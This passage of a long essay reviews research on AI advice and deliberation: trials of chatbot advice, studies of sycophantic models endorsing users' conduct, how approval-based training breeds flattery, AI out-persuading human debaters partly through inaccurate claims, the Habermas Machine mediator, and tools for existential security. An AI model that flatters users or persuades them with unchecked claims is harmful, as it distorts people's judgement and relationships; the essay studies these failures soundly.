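By then, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed suggestions from their chat. People followed high-stakes advice, meaning advice to do something consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, about as often as low-stakes advice. Those with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them did.

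The advice did not measurably improve well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the change in score was 0.09 worse for the advice group than for the hobby group (95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15 worse), perhaps because thinking about a problem is unpleasant. At the follow-up, it was 0.02 worse (interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than people who ignored it, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. This is probably because people who act on suggestions are readier to change something in their lives.

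The follow-up result is fairly precise, so a large short-term benefit over hobby chat is unlikely. The advice may still have helped, because the comparison group also talked to a friendly chatbot that made suggestions. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing a journal, especially when the subject was negative. That study measured momentary well-being, not whether the improvement lasts. If talking to a chatbot cheers people up whatever the subject, both groups in the British trial would have benefited.

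Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of whether someone decided well. Ines, the accountant who is thinking of becoming a teacher, would probably not have resigned by then. Someone who leaves a bad relationship may be miserable for the first month but be glad for years afterwards that they left.

Some other results were encouraging. Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors help train a filter to catch harmful advice. On later inspection, only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, these messages would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with impersonal advice, but not above the level of the hobby group.

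### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

If most people follow the advice they get, it matters a lot whether they reject bad advice. Early evidence was discouraging. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got different answers at different times. Participants who read one of these answers tended to move toward it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

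People do pay some attention to reasons, however. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This is good news for advisers that give their reasons, but it does not cover the harder case of a bad recommendation with a good-looking justification.

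The effect of AI advice can be tested more strictly when a decision has a right answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments in which people worked with an AI system. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. A plausible reason is that people who know a subject well are better at judging when to overrule the AI, in which case those who most need advice may be the worst at using it.

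Ines knows much better than any chatbot what she cares about, but she may know much less about teaching. By this reasoning, she should be much quicker to defer about teaching than about what she cares about, but a chatbot gives both kinds of advice in the same confident tone.

### Advisers that take the user's side

Suppose Peter's mother, Joan, may have to move into a care home, and Peter has told his sister that she has no say in the decision. He asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to say that. His sister isn't there to give her side, and Peter would like to hear that he was right.

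*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. Among replies that clearly took a position, the models' replies endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, but the models' replies supported the poster in 51% of cases. Choosing posts this way set the human rate at zero, so some disagreement was inevitable. But disagreement in half of such clear cases is hard to put down to chance, and the result held up when the researchers used other human judges.

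They then tested the effects of this in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read one AI-written reply. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average difference in these ratings between people with a sycophantic adviser and those with a critical one.

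| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. People thought less of a reply when they believed it came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. Of those with the critical adviser, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one.

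The live experiment is the closest to real life but the hardest to interpret. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They didn't include a neutral adviser because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody knows who was at fault in these disputes either, so some people with the critical adviser may have become willing to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence that sycophancy makes judgement worse. The live chats show that an adviser with a fixed opinion can noticeably change how people see their own quarrels in a single sitting.

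Participants could not easily protect themselves, because they called the sycophantic and critical chatbots fair or objective about equally often. In the live experiment, they also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

### How approval trains a flatterer

That preference is enough to produce sycophancy if developers train models on what users like. When developers train a language model against a reward model of users' preferences, they usually subtract a penalty of strength β from the reward for moving away from the language model's original behaviour.

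Suppose that agreeable and frank replies to Peter are equally good apart from their tone, and that users prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. After ideal training, the odds that the model gives an agreeable reply are the original odds multiplied by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β).

If the model was originally agreeable half the time, training with a penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by about 7.4, so the model becomes agreeable 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, it becomes agreeable 98% of the time. Even a slight user preference for agreement can have this effect, because training keeps shifting the model toward answers that earn more reward until the penalty offsets the gain. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since developers also use other rewards and users' preferences depend on the question.

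An AI adviser trained on approval has the same problem it was meant to help solve: it is an optimiser with a poor proxy, and it does best by confirming what people already think. People were supposed to use AI advisers to think beyond what they currently want, so that they could give other optimisers better goals. If an adviser leads Peter to decide that his sister deserves no say, he may then state his goals more clearly and confidently than before, but they will be worse goals.

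Evidence from real conversations fits this explanation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could be weakening users' control over their own beliefs and choices. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of these signs. Sharma and colleagues cautiously suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but ratings alone can't establish that. For example, someone who asks for a complete message to send to an ex-partner will probably be pleased to get one, and it might be a good message.

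Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic trained Claude on invented relationship problems that included these patterns of pushback, using grades from a copy of the model instead of users' approval. When the new models had to continue real conversations in which earlier models had given in, they were less sycophantic in every area of guidance. The grades are also a proxy, and a model rewarded for resisting pressure could learn to disagree for show, or to stand firm when the user has a good point. But they are probably a better proxy for good advice than users' approval, because they penalise flattery instead of rewarding it.

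### Telling persuasion from information

An adviser can mislead people by changing their minds as well as by agreeing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses.

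The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers moved people 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points further than that. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

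AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than the same debaters did once they had received eight hours of coaching.

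The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so it isn't clearly good news that people changed their minds when they were given more facts. People felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and their suspicion that the other side was making things up was almost unrelated to how often it did so (a correlation of 0.05). People therefore can't rely on feeling that they have learned something to distinguish a good informer from a good persuader.

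Researchers who know the right answers can test whether an adviser informs people or just persuades them. An adviser that informs people widens the gap between how often they accept true answers and how often they accept false ones. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 trial, people with a single adviser were right about 61% of the time before the conversation, so they accepted 61% of true answers and 39% of false ones, a gap of 22 points. Afterwards, they accepted 84% of the true answers that the adviser argued for and 63% of the false ones, a gap of 21 points. The adviser in that trial was almost purely a persuader, because it raised acceptance of both true and false answers by about 23 points without making people better at telling them apart.

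AI can also inform people by this standard. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other studies in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and one in which chatbots talked people into them. The same ability can evidently serve either purpose, depending on how developers train and instruct the system.

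The test is much less useful for the part of a decision that depends on values, because researchers have no answer key for how much Peter should care about his mother's safety compared with her wishes. They could still instruct an adviser to favour the care home with some families and Joan's own house with others. If families in similar situations mostly chose the option the adviser had been told to favour, their choices would reflect the instruction more than their own reasons.

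The effects of persuasion fade. After five to ten months, AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring for one-time decisions, because people may act while the adviser's influence is strongest. A patient who chooses eye surgery, for example, can't undo the operation when that influence fades. People also consult chatbots repeatedly, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

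### Dependence and loss of skill

Depending on an adviser isn't bad in itself, since everyone depends on doctors and accountants. It does harm if people stop asking others who would advise them better, or if they lose the ability to notice bad advice.

There is some evidence that AI can draw people away from each other. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI system were more likely to choose AI over a person the next time, though they made that choice immediately afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants talked to an assigned AI system every other day for three weeks, and the sycophantic system made dealing with other people seem less rewarding. If Peter gets used to an adviser that always understands him, his sister may start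 to seem unreasonable just because she disagrees.

Loss of judgement is harder to observe. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with substantially higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. In the worrying cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, passed definite moral judgement on people it had never heard from, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. If a service handled a million conversations a day, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean nearly a thousand such cases daily. The potential for disempowerment also grew over time, though changes in the models, their users or what people ask could each explain the increase.

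These signs of risk in transcripts don't show that anyone's judgement got worse. A person who lets Claude write a difficult letter may lose practice at writing such letters, or may learn from a good example. To find out, researchers would have to let people use an AI adviser for months, take it away, give them a new decision, and compare them with people who had never had the adviser. The trials by Luettgau, Cheng and their colleagues were much too short for this.

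### What would settle the question

The trials leave little doubt that AI advice changes what people do and how they see their own conduct, but they don't yet show that people choose better with it. To settle this, a trial could recruit people about to make a real decision, such as whether to change careers or have an elective operation, and randomly assign them to an ordinary chatbot, an AI adviser designed to help them deliberate, a conversation with a trained person, or their usual ways of deciding. Comparing the two AI advisers would show whether the special design is worth the effort, and comparing the designed adviser with the trained person would show whether AI adds anything beyond ordinary human attention.

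No single measure would be enough, because each of the standards for a good decision has its own weakness. A reasonable set would be:

| What to measure | When |
|---|---|
| Probabilities people give for the results of each option | Before the choice, scored after a year |
| Whether the choice survives the best case against it, put by someone else | A week after the advice |
| Whether people endorse the choice, and what those affected think of it | After one and two years |
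| Health, income and well-being | Every six months |
| How well people handle a new decision without AI | After a year |

The forecasts would show whether the adviser had informed people, and the case against the choice would show whether the adviser had merely persuaded them. Asking the other people affected would help to catch sycophancy, because Peter might be delighted with a decision that his mother and sister strongly disapproved of. The new decision would show whether people had lost or gained skill. Researchers should choose these measures in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever one favours the adviser.

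Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. In practice it would need more, because researchers can't stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT for two years. If 90% of the advised group and 30% of the comparison group used AI for the decision, the measured difference would shrink to about 60% of the true effect, and each group would need about 4,400 people. Recruiting them would be expensive but feasible, and some of the methods already exist. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a month-long study, conducted with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI system daily and were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters or not.

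The length is the bigger obstacle. A patient may know within a year whether an operation was worth having, but Ines would need to teach for at least two years to judge her decision, because the first year is a shock. By then, developers would have replaced the model that advised her several times. Researchers could keep the adviser's design fixed while updating the model it runs on, and recruit new participants each year to see whether the effect changed. This would test a way of giving advice rather than one product, which is closer to what the fifth premise is about.

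## AI help for groups deciding together

Even if a trial showed that individuals choose better with AI advice, a society would still have to combine their choices. The case for helping people deliberate is partly about society's goals, and people can all think carefully and still want different things.

The American rules for allocating donated kidneys are an example of writing such a goal down. In the early 2000s, the rules considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a success whose only serious limitation was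 that it took 20 years. Deliberation fixed a proxy that left things out, but 20 years is far too long if optimisers can change the world in months.

### Vague agreement and outvoted minorities

Peter, his sister and their mother, Joan, could each reach a considered judgement about where Joan should live and still disagree. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on what people would agree on if they were wiser, but a family or a council has to act on what people think now.

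Suppose Joan's council has some money for the care of older people, and five residents have to choose one of three statements:

- A: Pay relatives who give up work to look after someone.
- B: Support families who care for older people.
- C: Hire more professional carers.

Of five residents, two prefer A, then B, then C; two prefer C, then B, then A; and one prefers B, then A, then C. In head-to-head votes, B beats both A and C by three to two, although only one resident ranks it first. Everyone can accept B, partly because it doesn't specify what the council should spend the money on.

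If the fifth resident instead agrees with those who put A first, A beats both B and C by three to two, and two residents get the statement they like least. A rule based only on the unhappiest resident's preferences would go back to B. Whoever chooses the voting rule therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much vagueness to accept to protect a minority.

### How the Habermas Machine works

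The best-tested AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a private opinion, with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
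2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings, giving everyone equal weight, and picks a winner. The system repeats this to get several statements to show the group.
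5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the group ranks again.
7. Participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

A question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

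The predicted election lets the system try out many statements without asking people to read them all. It uses the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Sometimes there isn't, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method then compares chains of majority wins by the narrowest win in each. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all of them.

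The reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the result unfair even if every predicted vote counts equally. People's real rankings limit the effect of these errors, but people can only rank the statements the system shows them.

### What the experiments measured

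The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the comparison with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though not significantly better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

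The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, and their groups had no round of critiques. So the result shows that the AI writes a somewhat better first statement than a motivated amateur. Critiques improved the AI's statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time, and a further experiment showed that this wasn't just because they saw it later.

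The researchers measured how united a group was by the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after AI mediation, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, the score didn't change. Groups converged about as much on questions where the human mediator's statement had won, so mediation itself may explain the effect.

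The machine's statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the critiques, the weight rose to 36%. Participants still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, agreement rose as before, and opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

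The assembly heard no expert testimony, so these shifts came from other people's opinions and how the AI combined them. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people's views moved, but that doesn't rule one out. The machine's developers ran the assembly, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Habermas himself objected to the project, telling a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) explains what they might have misunderstood. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreement but may properly end without it. Because the machine always produces a statement, Palomo Hernández thinks it leaves no room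 for a group to discover that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He also objects that it takes people's preferences as given and doesn't let them argue with each other.

His claim about irreconcilable positions seems too strong. Participants can rate a statement poorly, and a statement can record a disagreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". But the reward model was trained on people's rankings of statements, so a statement in this form will be selected only if people tend to rank such statements highly. The complaint about arguing is harder to answer. Private mediation protects people from social pressure, but it also keeps them from questioning an opponent or building trust.

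People may also defer to the system for bad reasons. In a letter to *Science*, which MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and think the system is more objective than it is.

### Mapping the opinions of thousands

Researchers have tested the Habermas Machine only with small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that with thousands of people, optimising for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and finally the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every level.

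This arrangement can distort opinion, though. If each level followed a simple majority, 216 people out of 1,000 could determine the outcome, provided they sat six to a table at six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning people to tables at random makes this very unlikely, but it also leaves a scattered minority outnumbered at most tables.

Polis, an online platform, collects many short statements from participants instead of looking for a single one. Participants vote on each other's statements, and software groups the people who vote alike. Organisers can then see what divides the groups and what they share. Suppose 800 residents form one group and 200 another. A statement with 90% support in the large group and 10% in the small one has 74% support overall. A statement with 65% support in each group has less support overall, but it is a much better candidate for common ground. One way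 to find such statements is to multiply the two groups' levels of support, which gives 0.09 for the divisive statement and 0.42 for the shared one.

Votes on short statements reveal little about people's reasons. Language models can read longer answers, and researchers have used them to summarise Polis discussions. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents people's written opinions in proportion to how many people hold each one. If 40% of residents shared a view, about two of five statements should express it. Councils are trying related tools. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, took part in the first phase of the €1 million Waves trial, which dealt with adult social care.

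Even with good software, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. The AI groups reached full agreement much more often than the human ones. In one comparison of 98 groups, the gap was 34 percentage points for models in chat mode and 44 for models in reasoning mode. The AI groups' agreement also didn't track whether they were right. A council that relied on such representatives could conclude that its residents agreed when they didn't.

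### AI inside citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people who broadly represent the public, lets them hear evidence and asks them for recommendations. There have been more than 1,000 such assemblies and similar processes worldwide, according to Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext. They argue that assemblies also train people in skills that democracy needs, and that AI can either strengthen these skills or take their place. They list seven skills, including these four:

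| Skill | AI use that may weaken it | AI use that may strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Examining one's own values | An AI agent represents people in a simulated discussion | Prompts before the meeting ask people to state their values and notice tensions |
| Weighing evidence | A model presents ready-made conclusions | A model turns dense briefing papers into podcasts or videos |
| Facing disagreement | A model writes a consensus statement without people meeting | A model points out a strong objection that the group has passed over |
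| Reaching a shared judgement | A model summarises the discussion and hands the result back | A facilitator checks a rough summary, which the group then revises |

Some practitioners compare a ready-made summary to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. On this view, using the Habermas Machine without a facilitator would weaken people's ability to face disagreement. But a facilitator might strengthen that ability by having the group critique the machine's draft together.

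Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that decisions are better when the process exercises people's skills, and they call for research to measure how different designs affect those skills. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) gives some evidence on the quality of what assemblies produce. Small citizen panels discussed local climate policy, some with help from AI assistants that had information about the area. Council climate officers and an expert, who didn't know which group had produced which proposals, rated those of the AI-assisted groups about 37% better on average. The report also warns that the assistants may interrupt discussion and make people less confident, and it finds that groups still need human facilitators. So an assistant could improve a recommendation while weakening the skills of the people who write it, and ratings of the recommendation alone wouldn't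 reveal this.

### Who asks the question and who acts on the answer

Whoever runs a process can influence its result through the choice and wording of questions, before anyone has written an opinion. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from 175 examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández points out that one example asked whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which can suggest that taxes have already risen a lot. He accepts that participants could choose the questions instead. Organisers could also give different groups different wordings of the same question and report whether the answers differed.

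Participants can try to steer the result too. The machine is designed on the assumption that people write what they really think, but someone who uses it often may learn to exaggerate in ways that bring the statement closer to their own view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* calls for research on detecting and discouraging this. The temptation to exaggerate would be stronger if a council used the result to decide how to spend its money.

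A group's recommendations often change nothing, because officials are free to ignore them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to overlook that organised groups compete for power. A well-written statement doesn't give Joan power over a council that has already promised the money to someone else. Officials could promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly and explain any refusal. This wouldn't force them to act, but it would make ignoring people more embarrassing. The kidney consultation shows that officials sometimes do change the rules. However, cheap AI consultations could become so common that officials pay less attention to each one.

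### How to tell better goals from mere agreement

People can agree on a statement because they have learned something or just because it is too vague to reject. Researchers could test for vagueness with new cases. After Joan's neighbours have agreed on a statement about care, they could consider 20 pairs of families, and each neighbour could privately decide which family in each pair should get help. Outsiders who had seen only the statement would then predict the group's majority choices. If the statement were "Support families who care for older people", they would have to guess and would be right about half the time. A statement that gave priority to carers who had lost their income should let them do much better, and if it didn't, the group would have agreed on the wording without settling what it wanted.

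A precise statement can still be mistaken, so researchers could test whether a process corrects errors by putting a false claim about the cost of care in one opinion and checking whether the final statement relies on it. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, so it might well fail this test. Researchers could also give several separate groups the same evidence but different mediators and wordings. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the mediator or wording probably wouldn't be the reason. As with individual decisions, researchers could check later whether members still endorsed the result. They could also ask the outvoted minority whether the group had understood its objection.

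Some groups would do well on these tests without agreeing any more than before. Joan's neighbours might start by quarrelling about money in general and end up agreeing that the council should hire night carers, while still disagreeing about whether to pay relatives. Their agreement score on paying relatives wouldn't have changed, but the council would know much more about what they want.

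## Whether building such tools is a good use of effort

Many of the tools described so far are prototypes, and finishing them would take people and money that could go to other work. The sixth premise is that developers won't build enough of this help by default, and that a deliberate effort to build it does more good than harm. Supporters of such an effort hope it will change which technologies arrive first, though they don't expect it to stop dangerous ones from arriving.

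### Differential progress

*Differential progress* means speeding up protective or clarifying technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose that in ten years anyone will be able to order the parts of a deadly virus, and that screening systems that catch such orders will arrive in eleven. The world would be unprotected for a year. Bringing the screening forward by 18 months closes the gap, even though both technologies arrive either way.

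Paul Christiano, by then a donor to Ought and a member of its board, applied this idea to delegation in 2019. His example was that it is easier to get someone to run a conference that will earn high ratings than one that will help the participants work out how to get what they want. He thought that a way to delegate the second kind of job would improve AI that helps humanity cope with long-term challenges more than it would improve AI that designs new technologies or manipulates people. He thought this would be worth having even if factored evaluation turned out not to matter much for alignment, and he was more confident that delegation was a real problem than that he and his colleagues understood alignment correctly.

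A clearer understanding of delegation would benefit society in general, but he thought this alone justified only a modest group of researchers. Without the connection to AI, studying delegation wouldn't have been his first priority.

### Ought's attempt to change how developers build AI

Ought wanted to influence how developers built AI as well as which applications came first. In 2022, Ought said that to succeed, its research assistant, Elicit, had to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, partly by making careful reasoning practical for people who lacked the time or training for it. Elicit also had to show that developers could scale up a system whose reasoning people supervise step by step. Ought hoped that others would then copy the approach because it solved certain complex tasks better, rather than because it was safe.

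The plan depended on timing because Ought expected developers to find it hard to switch approaches later. In 2022 it thought supervised processes were still ahead, because most software used little machine learning, and for small, understandable jobs such as ranking search results. A successful example could therefore still influence which approach developers chose.

Forethought, a research group that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, calls this kind of work "differential paradigm development". Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that it works. Some ways of building AI may become dominant whatever anyone does, competing with rich developers is expensive, and promoting a new way of building AI may speed up AI as a whole more than a single application would. Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users in August 2022, which was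 respectable for a research tool but gave Ought little influence over how the largest companies trained their models. Those companies later made heavy use of rewards for correct final answers. Ought's hopes were partly met, since Forethought points out that agents made from language models and ordinary software are naturally fairly transparent. But Ought has had less success in changing how models are trained than in building a useful application.

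### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, language models were good enough for people to build such tools without changing how developers train the models. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for building such tools to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The table gives some of its examples.

| Tool | Failure it might prevent |
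|---|---|
| Forecasting systems with a strong record | Rivals act on different expectations about a new technology |
| Help with moral reflection | Humanity makes a subtle but catastrophic moral mistake |
| Negotiators that can handle confidential information | Companies or countries race because they never find a deal that suits both |
| Automatic checks on treaties | Everyone wants an agreement, but nobody trusts the others to keep it |
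| Automated alignment research | AI outgrows the methods for keeping it safe |

Tools for moral reflection are the only ones that mainly concern what people ought to want. The others would help people make predictions, reach agreement or carry out decisions.

Forethought suggests speeding up the development of these tools by collecting data, such as records of mistakes people made in decisions, and by writing tests that score how well a tool works. Supporters could also improve the software around a model, make the tools easier to use, or persuade whoever controls computing power to use it for them. Writing tests runs into Ought's original difficulty. A developer can score a negotiation tool by checking whether both sides did better than they would have without a deal, and a forecasting tool by waiting to see what happens, but moral reflection has no comparable score. Tests will therefore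 probably speed up work on forecasting and negotiation first, and on the tools closest to Ought's purpose last.

Forethought recommended that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such applications straight away, and thought more than half might reasonably do so later. These figures are judgements, and Forethought doesn't derive them from an estimate of how much good each extra person would do.

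That summer the Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start new projects, ran a twelve-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, from 14 July to 3 October, and paid each participant between $25,000 and $50,000 to work on a pilot project. The announcement said that AI for human reasoning could be "decisive in averting existential risk". In a later reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, someone involved in the programme wrote that several of the projects were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, but that it was uncertain whether there would be another fellowship. The foundation's work has also reached MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and where trainees can take on projects in the same area, according to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut*.

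In February 2026, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* described 19 possible tools in more detail. Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans were among the people who commented on drafts. One tool is a Socratic coach much like the one Lara and Deckers proposed. Another, a "guardian angel", would run in the background and warn people who were about to do something they might regret. It could warn Peter before he told his sister that she had no say in where their mother lived. But to do this reliably, it would have to predict what Peter would think after reflection, and Evans and Stuhlmüller had found such predictions hard to test in 2018.

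The programmes have produced a list of designs and a small group of people building some of them. If a project continues after its fellowship, someone wants to work on it or support it, but that isn't evidence that it helps anyone decide what they ought to do.

### Will companies build them anyway?

Companies can profit from selling tools that help people think, so a donor who funds such a tool may be paying for something that would have been built anyway. Forethought warns that if donors support an application, companies may do less of the same work, and automation may later make the result trivially easy to copy. Forethought finds it hard to imagine making an important application arrive decades sooner, and says the gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable ones.

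Forethought argues that having a tool even a few months sooner can change the order of events. Suppose AI will make a dangerous weapon easy to design in month 20, and a system for monitoring a ban on it would normally be ready in month 23. Speeding up the system by four months would make it ready before the weapon becomes easy to design. The same four months would matter much less for a tool due in month 10. Forethought also expects gains of many months or even years for tools that are hard to imagine or that customers have little reason to buy.

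Companies' record so far supports part of the objection. They have supplied advice on a scale that no non-profit could match, and Anthropic has worked to make its advice less sycophantic. But users still reward flattery with their approval, and Elicit has moved toward helping drug companies. Donors should probably leave general-purpose advisers to companies and pay for things that few customers will buy. One candidate is "epistemic virtue evals", Forethought's term for tests that would let people compare AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation. Companies could also start competing to do well on these tests, so a small amount of outside money might improve advisers that hundreds of millions of people already use.

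### Better reasoning also speeds up AI

A tool that helps people reason can also help them build more powerful AI. When a reader raised this concern in 2022, Ought replied that Elicit would greatly speed up AI research only if it was very useful, in which case it would be very useful for safety research too.

A tool that helps all AI researchers equally won't necessarily do more good than harm. Suppose dangerous AI is 11 years away and making it safe will take 12. If a tool makes both kinds of research 20% faster, dangerous AI arrives after about 9.2 years and the safety work is ready after 10. The gap shrinks from twelve months to ten, but the danger still comes first. If the tool makes only the safety work 20% faster, that work is ready a year before the danger arrives. So a tool has to help safety research more than other AI research. Ought partly accepted this, saying it wanted to concentrate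 on safety researchers but wasn't yet doing so very well.

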